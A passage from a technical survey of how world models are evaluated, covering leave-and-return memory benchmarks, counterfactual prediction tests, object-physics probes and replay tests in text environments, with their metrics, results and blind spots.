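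Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. DROID-SLAM can misjudge a path, and a tester can estimate by how much by running it on real video of a robot that pauses or retraces its route. The composition test is also only approximate, because redistributing a movement changes when the robot turns. Suppose a real robot drives one metre forward and then turns 10 degrees on the spot. If it instead takes two equal steps, each with half the distance and then half the turn, it ends up 4 centimetres from the first end point. With a 90-degree turn, the gap is 38 centimetres. Wang and colleagues use short windows for this reason. Negating a step that both moves and turns does not exactly reverse it either, so even a perfect model could have errors above zero on two of the three rules. Comparisons between models on the same test are therefore safer than the absolute scores.

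### Leaving a place and coming back

Leave-and-return tests apply the same rules to longer trips. When the camera leaves a place and comes back, the place should be unchanged. A video model can generate a convincing next frame without storing what is behind the camera, so these tests check whether it keeps information that next-frame prediction rarely needs.

#### LoopBench

*Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (Wu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, which names each path after the places it visits. ABA goes straight out and back, ABCA is a triangle and ABCDA is a square. The tester compares the frames the model generated at A on the first visit with those it generated on the return, using LPIPS and the cosine similarity between features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. A higher cosine similarity is better.

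The main experiments used Matrix-Game 2, a game world model with 1.3 billion parameters. By default, it attends only to the last six compressed frames, so on a long trip it has no direct access to the first visit. The researchers compared this with their own method, WorldTrace, which keeps the six-frame limit but uses four of the slots for older material. The table shows the results on the ABA path, averaged over 51 rollouts. A chunk is three compressed frames.

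| Length of trip | Standard, similarity | Standard, LPIPS | WorldTrace, similarity | WorldTrace, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chunks | 0.805 | 0.525 | 0.891 | 0.460 |
| 16 chunks | 0.577 | 0.643 | 0.798 | 0.512 |
| 32 chunks | 0.422 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.537 |

At 128 chunks, the similarity was 0.251 for the standard model and 0.698 with WorldTrace. The number of stops mattered much less than the length of the trip. On trips of 16 or 17 chunks, the standard model scored 0.577 with one stop, 0.627 with two and 0.599 with three.

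WorldTrace changes only the past information available to the model, not its trained weights, so its gains are good evidence that forgetting caused much of the standard model's failure. Storing averages of old frames did not help, with a mean similarity of 0.576 over all 12 test conditions, compared with 0.587 for the standard model. Storing whole frames from earlier scenes raised the mean to 0.715, and combining the two raised it to 0.778.

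The exception was a full turn on the spot, where WorldTrace raised the similarity only from 0.406 to 0.423, possibly because the generated camera does not turn exactly 360 degrees, in which case the two views would differ even with perfect memory.

#### Revisit-Bench

LoopBench compares two generated views, so a model can invent any place A as long as it generates the same one both times. Revisit-Bench, from *Learning to Retrieve* (2026), uses a real photograph as its reference. It takes 300 real camera paths through static scenes and changes each one so that the camera returns to its starting point. In one version, the camera travels for 40 frames and then retraces its path, so frame 80 should match the photograph that the model started from. In the other, it turns back after 24 frames, reaches the start at frame 48 and then sets off again.

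The main score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the pixels match more closely. The ten models tested scored between 13.81 and 17.29 decibels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the lowest score means a typical error of 52 levels and the highest means 35, so even the best return was far from an exact match. The best model was a version of SANA-WM that the researchers had trained to retrieve earlier views. The original SANA-WM scored 15.52 decibels.

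#### MIND

*MIND* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on ten short paths of simple movements and turns. Each path lasts 24 frames, and the model then retraces it. The error is the mean squared difference between the pixels of each frame on the way out and its counterpart on the way back. In first-person scenes, Matrix-Game 2 had an error of 0.0306. The researchers' own model, MIND-World, had an error of 0.0359 when it started from a single image and 0.0309 when it was first given a longer clip.

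Matrix-Game 2 had the lowest error, but its behavior on one path makes that result less impressive. The instructions were to move left and then right, back to the start. Matrix-Game 2 stood still when it should have moved left, and ended far to the right of where it began. MIND-World moved left but failed to get back. Both models broke the return rule, and memory alone doesn't explain either failure.

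#### iWorld-Bench

*iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 models on 200 memory tasks with circular or out-and-back paths. The memory symmetry score compares the pixels of frames equally far before and after the video's midpoint. The trajectory alignment score uses ViPE, a program that estimates camera paths, to check whether the movements on the way back mirror those on the way out.

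The model AC3D had the highest memory symmetry, 0.907, but its score for moving in the commanded direction was only 0.579, the third lowest. RealCam-I2V ranked fourth for symmetry and second to last for direction. HY-World 1.5 did well on both, with 0.848 for symmetry and the best direction score, 0.747. High symmetry is therefore compatible with both good and poor control. How well AC3D follows instructions depends on their form. When the researchers supplied detailed camera paths instead of simple commands, it followed them better than the other six models they tested this way.

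In that separate camera-following task, Fang and colleagues control for errors in the path estimates by running ViPE on both the generated video and the matching real video, so errors common to the two largely cancel.

### Passing by standing still

A model can pass a return test by ignoring every command and repeating its first frame. Such a model scores perfectly on LoopBench's similarity measure, MIND's pixel error and iWorld-Bench's memory symmetry. The second version of Revisit-Bench keeps the camera moving after the return to discourage such solutions, but a frozen video would still match the photograph exactly at frame 48. The benchmark's separate measure of camera movement would detect the lack of movement.

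Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, build the correction into the score. For each return, they measure three similarities within the same video:

- $S_{\text{return}}$, between the first visit and the return
- $S_{\text{control}}$, between two frames about equally far apart in time that are not a return
- $S_{\text{near}}$, between two frames close together in time

The normalised memory ratio is

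$$\text{NMR} = \frac{S_{\text{return}} - S_{\text{control}}}{S_{\text{near}} - S_{\text{control}}}.$$

Suppose nearby frames have a similarity of 0.9 and the control frames 0.4. A return similarity of 0.8 then gives a ratio of 0.8, and a return similarity of 0.45 gives a ratio of 0.1. In a nearly frozen video, all three similarities are almost equal, so the numerator and denominator are both close to zero. The ratio is therefore reliable only when the view changes enough.

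Gu and colleagues tested seven models on 100 scenes with three return paths each. The new ratio was less correlated with the amount of motion in the video than plain return similarity was (0.072 against 0.207 in absolute value). The ratio agreed only moderately with people's judgements of consistency (rank correlation 0.547). Even the strongest models did worse on the longer closed loops.

This correction does not separate memory errors from steering errors. R2M-Bench uses the commands to decide when the camera has returned to an earlier view, without checking where the camera actually went. If a model turns 80 degrees when the command is 90, the test compares two different views and counts the difference as forgetting. A tester can reduce this problem by estimating the camera's actual path and comparing only frames with matching positions, but the result then depends on the estimator.

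### When similarity misleads

Small shifts can produce large errors when images are compared pixel by pixel. If a wall has black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, and the model returns to the right place but one pixel to the side, every pixel is wrong. The mean squared error is then 1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A plain grey wall would have an error of only 0.25, even though it has no stripes. Changes in lighting have a similar effect. Features from an image network are less sensitive to such differences, but comparing them may also miss a real change, such as one chair replacing another.

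The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In a loop test in *Learning to Retrieve*, the paper's own method did better than an earlier method, Context as Memory, on PSNR (13.14 vs. 11.07) but worse on LPIPS (0.603 vs. 0.543). On LoopBench's 180-degree turn, WorldTrace likewise had the better feature similarity but the worse LPIPS. Reporting several measures, with some human checks, is safer than relying on one.

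### Places that change out of sight

All of these tests assume that the place stays the same while the camera is away, but many real places change. Suppose room 1 of the corridor has a lamp that goes out after three moves. A walker who makes the four moves RRLL returns to room 1 and should find the lamp off. A correct model therefore fails the ordinary return test, while a model that stops time in unseen rooms passes it. The lamp's timer is part of the state, so the walker has returned to the same room but not to the same state. Waiting also changes the state, so a test can no longer treat it as doing nothing.

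*WorldMemBench* (2026) tests static and changing scenes separately. For static scenes, it compares the view at several successive camera returns with one fixed reference, and memory declined with each return in the nine models it evaluates. For what it calls dynamic memory, it uses event-specific checklists. A checklist could include, for example, whether a burning candle is shorter when the camera returns, which a similarity score cannot determine.

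The rules of the actions can still expose errors if both rollouts take equally long. In the corridor, RRLL and WWWW both last four moves and end in room 1, so the lamp should be off after either. A model that stops time in unseen rooms leaves the lamp on after RRLL but turns it off after WWWW, and this mismatch reveals the error without a recording. The comparison works only if the walker's movements do not affect the lamp, and it requires many rollouts of each kind when chance is involved. It would also miss the error in a model where the lamp never goes out, because the lamp would be on after both rollouts.

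## Changing the action and holding the rest fixed

The rules in the last section apply to rollouts that should end in the same state. A planner also has to predict how the outcome would differ if it chose another action. An ordinary prediction under a new action uses only what the agent knows before it acts. A counterfactual rollout predicts what would have happened from the same situation if the actions had been different, and it can also use what the agent learned from the real outcome.

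### Inferring what was hidden

Suppose the corridor's floor has a 50% chance of being icy on each turn, and no move works on ice. A walker in room 3 tries R and stays in place. Before that turn, the right prediction for L was a 50% chance of reaching room 2. After it, the right conclusion is that L would also have left the walker in room 3, because the failed move shows that the floor was icy.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides this reasoning into three steps, which *Filtered-CoPhy* (2022) applies to videos of moving objects:

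1. Infer the hidden facts from what happened (the floor was icy).
2. Keep those facts and change the action (L instead of R).
3. Predict the outcome (the walker stays in room 3).

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, write the next state as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$, where $u_t$ stands for all the chance events of that step and $f$ has no randomness of its own. If $o$ is the observed transition and $u$ has finitely many values, the counterfactual probability of reaching $s'$ with action $a$ is

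$$p(s' \mid s, a, o) = \sum_u p(u \mid o)\,\mathbf{1}[s' = f(s, a, u)].$$

An ordinary world model weights each $u$ by how often it occurs in general, while the counterfactual uses only the values of $u$ that could have produced $o$. Kim and colleagues compare this to the difference between generating a picture and editing one.

A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. If it assumes ice on only 10% of turns, its forecasts are poor, but it can still infer the ice from a failed move and answer the counterfactual correctly. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for models that turn random noise into a next state and can run that process backwards. Counterfactuals can also be easier than forecasts, because in a chaotic world a model can take the weather from the record instead of predicting it. A good counterfactual score is therefore weak evidence of good long-range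 forecasts, and a tester should compare it with the score for copying the recorded outcome unchanged.

The term "counterfactual" is often used more loosely. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses "counterfactual rollouts" to mean alternative action sequences that start from one shared history. These rollouts don't use any later observations, so by the definition here they are ordinary predictions under new actions.

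### One action per situation

Recorded data rarely tests counterfactuals because, as *Valerant* (2026) points out, in the physical world we can observe only the outcome of the action the agent took. The recording of the icy turn doesn't show what would have happened under L. A tester can check the ordinary prediction against other turns on which a walker tried L in room 3, but no number of those turns can settle the counterfactual for the icy turn.

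To see why, suppose the ice is replaced by a wind that blows left or right at random on each turn, and the walker can move only in the direction it blows. Every move still works half the time, so recordings from the icy and windy corridors have the same statistics. But if R fails in the windy corridor, the wind must have been blowing left, so L would have worked. Kim and colleagues note that several causal models can fit the same process. Any of those models will do for their purpose, which is to reduce the noise in an agent's training signal, but a tester who wants the true answer needs to know how the chance events work.

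A model can also learn to ignore the action. If every recorded walker goes right from room 3, a model can predict the next room without using the move. This can happen even when the action varies in the training data. *IMPLY* adapted Cosmos-Predict2-2B, a video model, to clips of a puck striking a box at different speeds. The generated scenes looked faithful, but the box slid 26 mm at every commanded speed, while the true slides ranged from 26 to 159 mm. In their survey of embodied world models, Wang and colleagues list causal intervention testing as an open challenge.

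### Simulators that can be reset

In a simulator, a tester can go back to the start, keep every hidden value the same and change one thing. *CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019) is an early large test of this kind, with 300,000 simulated experiments on block towers, bouncing balls and collisions. The model receives a six-second video and the first frame of a second version, in which one object has been moved or removed. It must predict how the objects will move in the second version. Their masses and friction are the same in both versions, but the model is never given these values.

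This test changes the starting position rather than an action, but the three steps are the same. The researchers made sure that at least two combinations of hidden values led to clearly different outcomes in every setup, so the new first frame was not enough to predict the result. According to *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), related tests such as CRAFT use multiple-choice questions about videos, whereas this one requires a precise final state.

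The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted positions, which can be compared only within a row. The ordinary forecaster sees the new first frame, and the counterfactual model also sees the original video.

| Scenario | Copy the original outcome | Ordinary forecaster | Counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three blocks | 0.601 | 0.318 | 0.294 |
| Four balls | 2.688 | 4.785 | 1.978 |
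| Collisions | 0.665 | 0.701 | 0.173 |

The original video helped only slightly with the towers, which start at rest, and much more with the moving objects. Part of that larger gain probably comes from velocity, which, like the hidden values, a single frame doesn't show. Copying the original outcome also beat the ordinary forecaster in both scenarios with moving objects, so a model can beat a forecaster without inferring the hidden values.

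People found the tower task hard. In images 448 pixels wide, 100 participants missed the blocks' final positions by an average of 58.6 pixels when they saw only the new frame, and by 54.5 when they had also watched the original video. Guessing that no block would move gave an error of 32.8 pixels, and the counterfactual model's error was 28.3.

### Worlds that change after exploration

Other tests let an agent explore a world before giving it a task there. One is WorldTest, which Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. In the first phase, the agent acts freely, without rewards, and can reset the world to its initial state any number of times. In the second, the tester alters the world or hides part of it, sets a goal and scores the agent's behaviour. Because only behaviour is scored, people and AI systems can take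 the same test, whatever form their world models have.

AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of plant growth. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. Each world has three tasks:

- **Masked-frame prediction:** The agent watches a sequence with some cells covered and chooses the missing part of the last frame from six options.
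- **Change detection:** One rule changes during play, and the agent has to find the first step at which the world departs from the old rules.
- **Planning:** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement, without resets.

Two of these tasks resemble counterfactual reasoning. To detect a change, an agent must compare what happened with what could have happened under the old rules. For masked frames, Warrier and colleagues describe a method that samples many rollouts, discards those that contradict the visible cells, and picks the most common option among the rest. Discarding rollouts corresponds to Pearl's first step, because it uses the visible cells to narrow down which chance events took place.

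Humans scored 90.2%. The best of the five models in the main study, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, added later, scored 39.9% overall, with 19.8% on change detection, 44.2% on masked frames and 55.8% on planning. Random guessing would score 16.7% on masked frames, and an agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the planning goal about 40% of the time.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people, collected 20 attempts at each problem, and used the 80th percentile of the scores, rather than the average, as the human score. On a problem scored 0 or 1, five successes in 20 attempts are therefore enough for a human score of 1, while each model had only one attempt. More capable models have since replaced all of those tested, so the gap may be smaller now.

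An agent can score low on AutumnBench even if its world model is correct. The researchers gave one program the exact rules of every world, and it still did worse than the human benchmark on all three types of task. For planning, it searched at most ten steps ahead. Success on AutumnBench depends on inference and search as well as on accurate predictions.

Resets are more informative about counterfactuals, because resetting and changing one action is the closest an agent can get to seeing two futures of the same situation. People reset at least once in every world, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. People also tended to repeat similar moves after a reset. On a measure of overlap between the moves before and after, they averaged 0.637, compared with 0.188 to 0.360 for the models. This suggests that people were running controlled experiments, although Warrier and colleagues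 caution that they have not shown resets caused the higher scores.

### An object of unknown mass and friction

When a hidden fact lasts, a tester can check a counterfactual without a reset. A box keeps its mass and friction from one strike to the next, so striking it again at another speed shows what that speed would have done before. In a simple model of a puck hitting a box head-on, the box slides a distance

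$$d = k v^2, \qquad k = \frac{1}{2\mu g}\left(\frac{(1+e)\,m_p}{m_p + m}\right)^2,$$

where $v$ is the puck's speed, $m_p$ and $m$ are the masses of the puck and the box, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $e$ measures how strongly the two bounce apart. If a strike at 0.5 metres per second moves the box 5 cm, then $k = 0.2$, and a strike at 0.7 metres per second would have moved it 9.8 cm. Pearl's steps are to work out $k$, keep it and change $v$. In this simple model, a light box with high friction can have the same $k$ as a heavy one with low friction, but the prediction needs only $k$.

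*CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) tests this with simulated boxes whose appearance gives no clue to their mass or friction. The predictor receives clips of a box struck at 0.45 and 0.75 metres per second, then a third clip, at a new speed, that stops at the moment of contact. It must predict how far the box will slide. The paper converts the clips into numbers with eight methods, from raw pixels to large video networks, and fits a linear predictor to each method's output.

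The speed of the third strike alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.524. Adding the two earlier clips raised it to between 0.977 and 0.996, and replacing them with another box's clips lowered it back to about 0.5. This swap is a useful control because any accuracy that remains after it cannot come from evidence about the box itself.

However, the test did little to show which method was best, because an easy scene can hide almost all of the differences between methods. A network with random weights scored 0.977, nearly as high as V-JEPA 2, Meta's video network, at 0.995, because the slide is directly visible in the pixel positions when the camera is fixed. When Mehta and Baviskar varied the camera, lighting and clutter from clip to clip, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.974 and the random network scored 0.476.

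### The object that the rollouts imply

*IMPLY*, by the same two researchers, uses these strikes to test whether a world model's rollouts describe the right box. The model rolls out strikes at five new speeds $v_k$, and a separate program reads the slide $\hat{d}_k$ from each rollout. A search then finds the single mass and friction that best explain all five slides. With two observed strikes at speeds $v^c_j$ and slides $d^c_j$ added to the fit, it minimises

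$$\sum_{j=1}^{2}\big(f(v^c_j, m, \mu) - \log d^c_j\big)^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(f(v_k, m, \mu) - \log \hat{d}_k\big)^2,$$

where $f$ is the logarithm of the slide according to a physics simulator. The root mean square of the remaining differences is the anchored disagreement. Leaving out the first sum gives the self-disagreement, which depends only on the rollouts.

The researchers first tried both scores on 200 boxes with artificial models whose faults they had chosen themselves:

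| Artificial model | Self-disagreement | Anchored disagreement | True error (log slide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct physics | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| A different mass and friction in each rollout | 0.310 | 0.276 | 0.368 |
| Always the typical slide for that speed | 0.006 | 0.165 | 0.368 |
| The box never moves | 4.715 | 4.114 | 6.516 |

Without the anchor, the model that ignored the box scored almost the same on consistency as the correct one, because its rollouts all described the same typical box and a single mass and friction could explain them all. The anchored score separated the two models perfectly. A model that predicted the box would never move was easy to catch with or without the anchor, since no mass and friction in the simulator's range would keep the box still at every speed.

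The simple formula for $d$ explains why the anchor works. On a logarithmic scale, using the wrong $k$ shifts every predicted slide by the same amount, $\delta$. With $K$ rollouts and $n$ observed strikes, the best single box leaves a disagreement of

$$\frac{\sqrt{Kn}}{K+n}\,|\delta|.$$

For five rollouts and two strikes, this is $0.45\,|\delta|$. An average error of 0.368 gives 0.166, close to the measured 0.165. With no observed strikes, $n = 0$ and the disagreement is zero, however large $\delta$ is. Generating more rollouts doesn't help, because comparing them can't reveal an error they all share. The tester needs evidence from the actual case to detect it.

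That evidence has to be fairly precise. When the researchers added random errors of roughly 20% to the slides measured from the rollouts, the anchored score ranked the model that ignored the box below the correct model in only 78% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

#### Results with a learned model

The main experiment used V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the effects of actions in its internal representation. The researchers trained its predictor further on 1,500 boxes and tested it on 300 new ones. They gave the model the start of the new strike, either alone or with earlier clips of the same box or a different one. The last row gives results for a version trained without earlier clips and tested on 500 boxes.

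| Earlier clips | Correlation with true slides | True error | Self-disagreement | Anchored disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same box | 0.91 | 0.337 | 0.159 | 0.195 |
| Another box | 0.05 | 0.597 | 0.153 | 0.299 |
| None | 0.00 | 1.136 | 0.472 | 0.612 |
| None, in training or testing | 0.03 | 0.470 | 0.158 | 0.244 |

The correlation, which compares average slides across boxes, fell from 0.91 to 0.05 when the clips came from another box, so the model was clearly using the clips. Self-disagreement barely changed, and it favoured the right clips for only 52% of boxes. Anchored disagreement favoured them for 73%, and for 75% in a second training run. In all four conditions, anchored disagreement had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the true error, compared with at most 0.33 for self-disagreement.

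The score also helped the researchers choose between rollouts. For each box, they took the three sets of rollouts from the model trained with earlier clips and kept the set with the lowest anchored disagreement. The average error was 0.306, close to the 0.303 that perfect choices would give. Choosing by self-disagreement gave 0.463, and choosing the set closest to the consensus gave 0.392.

Even with the right clips, V-JEPA 2-AC was not very accurate. An error of 0.337 on the logarithmic scale means its predicted slide distances were typically off by a factor of about 1.4. The artificial model that ignored the box was only slightly worse, at 0.368. The correlation of 0.91 shows that V-JEPA 2-AC predicted longer slides for the boxes that slid further, but not that the predicted distances were accurate.

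#### Limits of the test

The results don't show that world models generally infer mass and friction, because they come from one model that learned to use the earlier clips during the extra training. The researchers did not score their adapted version of Cosmos-Predict2, because its rollouts did not respond to the speed. V-JEPA 2-AC's rollouts were deterministic, so the score has not been tried on several random futures from one learned model.

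The method also requires a simulator that matches the real physics. Anyone with such a simulator and two observed strikes could fit the box's mass and friction and predict the next slide without a world model. So for now, the score is more useful for checking a world model than for making better predictions. On a real table, the simulator's errors would affect the score. The test also covers only one kind of contact.

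The high correlations with the true error are less surprising given how close the new strikes were in speed to the observed ones. In the original test, the observed strikes were at 0.45 and 0.75 metres per second and the new ones were between 0.40 and 0.85. A model that matches two slides in that range is likely to be nearly right about the others. Gentle pushes might be much less informative about a strike hard enough to tip the box over.

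### When little moves

The artificial model in which the box never moved has a counterpart in real robot systems. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, studied world action models, which predict a robot's actions together with the future observations. They measure what they call action-state consistency as

$$c_t = \exp\big(-\alpha\, d(o_{t+\Delta}, \hat{o}_{t+\Delta})\big),$$

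where $\hat{o}_{t+\Delta}$ is the predicted observation, $o_{t+\Delta}$ is the real one after the robot carries out the actions, $d$ is the squared difference between their internal representations and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Despite its name, this score measures fidelity, because it compares the prediction with the environment (here a simulated one).

The researchers tested Cosmos-Policy on kitchen tasks and LingBot-VA on two-armed tasks. Successful attempts generally had higher consistency than failed ones. A simple classifier distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers calculated these figures only for tasks in which successful attempts had the higher average consistency, so the figures overstate how well the score would work on a new task.

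In the remaining tasks, failed attempts scored at least as high as successful ones. Often the robot had stalled and the scene had almost stopped changing, which made the next observation easy to predict. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse. Across all the data, consistency was negatively correlated with the amount of change in the scene (−0.47 for Cosmos-Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA). As with the frozen videos that pass return tests, a high score may mean only that little moved. Comparing the error with the no-change baseline's error would help detect this.

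A robot choosing its next action can't compare each option with the real outcome, because it can carry out only one. Ruan and colleagues therefore had the model sample eight possible futures and used their average in place of the real outcome. The robot followed the future closest to that average. The success rate rose from 66.6% to 67.3% on the kitchen tasks and from 90.2% to 93.0% on the two-armed ones. The kitchen gain is about eight extra successes in 1,200 trials, which could easily be due to chance.

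Averaging removes errors that vary between samples, but not errors they all share. If every sampled future is based on a typical box, the average will be too. In *IMPLY*'s test with artificial models, choosing by consensus gave a median miss of 8.6 mm, slightly worse than the 7.1 mm from taking the first candidate. Choosing by anchored disagreement gave 1.5 mm.

Evidence from the actual case is also useful only if it depends on the hidden fact. In the tests by Mehta and Baviskar, a clip of the box that ended at contact gave no useful information beyond the speed of the strike, because the box's appearance was unrelated to its mass and friction. Footage of the box sliding after one strike would have helped, but filming it from more angles before contact would not.

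## Replaying the same actions in the real environment

A complete run of the same actions in the real environment gives the fullest evidence of what happens in an actual case. A tester can get this evidence in two ways. In model-to-real replay, an agent acts inside the model, and the tester then carries out the same actions in the real environment. In real-to-model replay, the tester feeds recorded real actions to the model and compares its predictions with the recording.

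The two methods catch different errors. In the faulty corridor model described earlier, R leaves a walker in room 3 where it is. Suppose an agent has to finish in room 2 and plays RRRL. In the model, it passes through rooms 2, 3 and 3 and succeeds by ending in room 2. In the real corridor, the same moves lead through rooms 2, 3 and 4 to room 3, so the replay fails. An agent looks for actions that succeed in the model, so model-to-real replay is good at finding errors that make a task look easier than it is, but it misses errors in places where the agent has no reason to go. Real-to-model replay can only find errors that affect the recorded moves, so it would miss the corridor error if every recorded walker turned back at room 3.

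### Acting inside a simulated text world

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues applied model-to-real replay to the Qwen2.5-7B model described earlier. They had trained it on games played by GPT-4o: 40,000 each for ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and TextWorld (text adventures), and 70,000 for WebShop. Seven language models then acted as agents, both in the real environments and inside the trained model. The main score is the consistency ratio:

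$$\text{consistency ratio} = \frac{\text{success rate on replay}}{\text{success rate in real play}}.$$

The table gives averages over the seven agents.

| Environment | Next-state accuracy | Success in real play | Success inside the model | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
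| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

Next-state accuracy predicts the ratio poorly. TextWorld has the lowest accuracy of the four but the second-highest ratio. The accuracy score requires an exact match, but TextWorld can describe the same state in several ways. If every mismatch were a real error and the errors were independent, only 3% of ten-step runs would be error-free, so most of the mismatches were probably harmless.

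In WebShop, the errors did matter because the model has to make up search results, and an agent can't buy those invented products in the real shop. When the researchers started the rollouts with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Most of that agent's shortfall therefore came from the search results, which the model had no way to predict, rather than from a gradual build-up of small errors.

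The ALFWorld and SciWorld results also depend on the full description of the initial state that the model received, which included the contents of closed cupboards that the agent couldn't see. The high ratios show that the model could keep a known state up to date over many steps, but they are weaker evidence that it could infer a hidden one. The TextWorld model, however, did well without such a description.

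#### What the averages hide

Results for single agents are much more varied than the averages suggest:

| Agent and environment | Real play | Inside the model | Replay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, TextWorld | 97.4% | 100.0% | 69.4% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, TextWorld | 100.0% | 100.0% | 76.3% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, SciWorld | 36.8% | 50.0% | 36.6% | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SciWorld | 66.0% | 45.6% | 58.0% | 0.88 |
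| GPT-4.1, SciWorld | 43.4% | 45.8% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini, WebShop | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.16 |

GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every TextWorld game inside the model, but 31% of those successes were false. The average ratio was still 0.92 because four of the other agents had ratios of 0.99 or 1.00.

A ratio close to 1 can also hide false successes. GPT-4 Turbo has a ratio of 0.99 on SciWorld, yet it succeeded in 50.0% of tasks inside the world model and 36.6% on replay, so more than a quarter of its successes in the world model must have been false. The world model was too strict for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because at least 12% of its runs failed there but succeeded in the real environment.

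The ratio misses these errors because it doesn't include success inside the model. It compares two attempts at a task, one where the agent saw real observations and one where it saw predicted ones. The agent may choose different actions in each, by chance or because the model's replies led it to a better plan. If it does better in the model and its actions also work in reality, the ratio exceeds 1, as it did for GPT-4.1.

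The two attempts needn't succeed at the same tasks either. Suppose an agent solves the first 50 of 100 tasks in real play, and its replayed actions solve only the other 50. The ratio is 1, although the outcomes differ on every task. A tester who has the individual runs can instead count how many succeeded only in the model, only on replay, in both or in neither, so that the two kinds of mismatch don't cancel out.

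Even those counts wouldn't show whether the model predicted the intermediate states correctly. An agent may open a cupboard that the model wrongly describes as empty, look elsewhere and finish its task. The replay then succeeds, and the score doesn't reflect the error. Replay can also understate an agent's ability, because the agent can't react to what happens in the real environment. If GPT-4o-mini had seen that a door was still locked, it might have tried another key, and its 97.4% success rate in real play suggests that it often recovers from such problems.

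#### Weak agents and the choice of average

Li and colleagues suggest that weaker agents take aimless actions unlike those in GPT-4o's games, which puts the world model in situations missing from its training data. This fits the GPT-4o-mini results in TextWorld and WebShop, but not in ALFWorld, where GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 1.00. The WebShop ratio of 0.16 is very uncertain because a success rate of 1.0% on at most 200 test games means only one or two successful replays.

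The researchers tested the explanation by training two new SciWorld models, one on 4,000 games from GPT-4o and one on 1,000 games from each of four agents. They then tested both models with four other agents. The average ratio rose from 0.83 with the single-agent data to 0.91 with the mixed data, and GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

However, most of the average gain comes from the averaging method. These two figures are means of the agents' ratios, whereas the averages in the main results divide mean success on replay by mean success in real play. By that method, the ratio rises only from 0.90 to 0.91, because mean success on replay hardly changed (33.3% and 33.7%). Mean success inside the model changed much more, from 25.9% to 43.5%, so the model underestimated these agents' success before the mixed data and overestimated it afterward.

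The choice also affects the main results. For WebShop, the researchers divide the means and get an average ratio of 0.67, but the mean of the seven ratios is 0.59. Dividing the means gives more weight to agents that often succeed, while averaging the ratios gives an agent with one or two successes as much weight as the best one. The agents all date from 2024 and 2025, and the ratio depends strongly on the agent's behaviour, so the figures may not carry over to current agents.

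### Five steps with recorded actions

Real-to-model replay lets researchers check every predicted state. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used it in seven text environments, including ALFWorld, SciWorld and WebShop. Its world models are Python programs that a language model writes from recorded games. Each program stores the state, such as which objects are in which drawer, updates it after each action and then outputs what the agent should see.

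Replay also helps build these programs. A checker runs each program on recorded games and collects its wrong predictions, and the language model proposes repairs. The method keeps a repair only if it reduces errors on a separate set of games. A variant called PatchWorld-Residual adds a lookup table of exact texts from the training games. It uses an entry only if the same observation and action always had the same result.

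In the rollout test, each model received the true first observation and the recorded actions, but used its own predictions in place of the later observations. The score is token F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and real words, where 1 is a perfect match. LLM-Direct is a language model that predicts each observation after seeing three example transitions, and WorldCoder and PoE-World are earlier methods that write programs. All of them used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model released in 2025.

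| Method | Step 1 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Direct | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| WorldCoder | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| PoE-World | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| PatchWorld-Simple (no lookup table) | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| PatchWorld-Residual | 0.69 | 0.58 |

LLM-Direct, WorldCoder and PoE-World scored almost the same after one step, but PoE-World was clearly behind by the fifth. PatchWorld-Residual lost its early lead, and its step 5 score is too close to those of LLM-Direct and WorldCoder to rank it against them, since rebuilding the Residual programs five times changed even their one-step scores by about 0.02.

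Token F1 has the same weakness as exact matching because it also measures wording, not the state. "You take mug 1 from shelf 2" and "You take mug 1 from shelf 3" share six of their seven words and score 0.86, although one of them names the wrong shelf. A correct description in different words could score far lower. Li and colleagues point out in their survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* that, in general, a text state rarely has a single correct successor.

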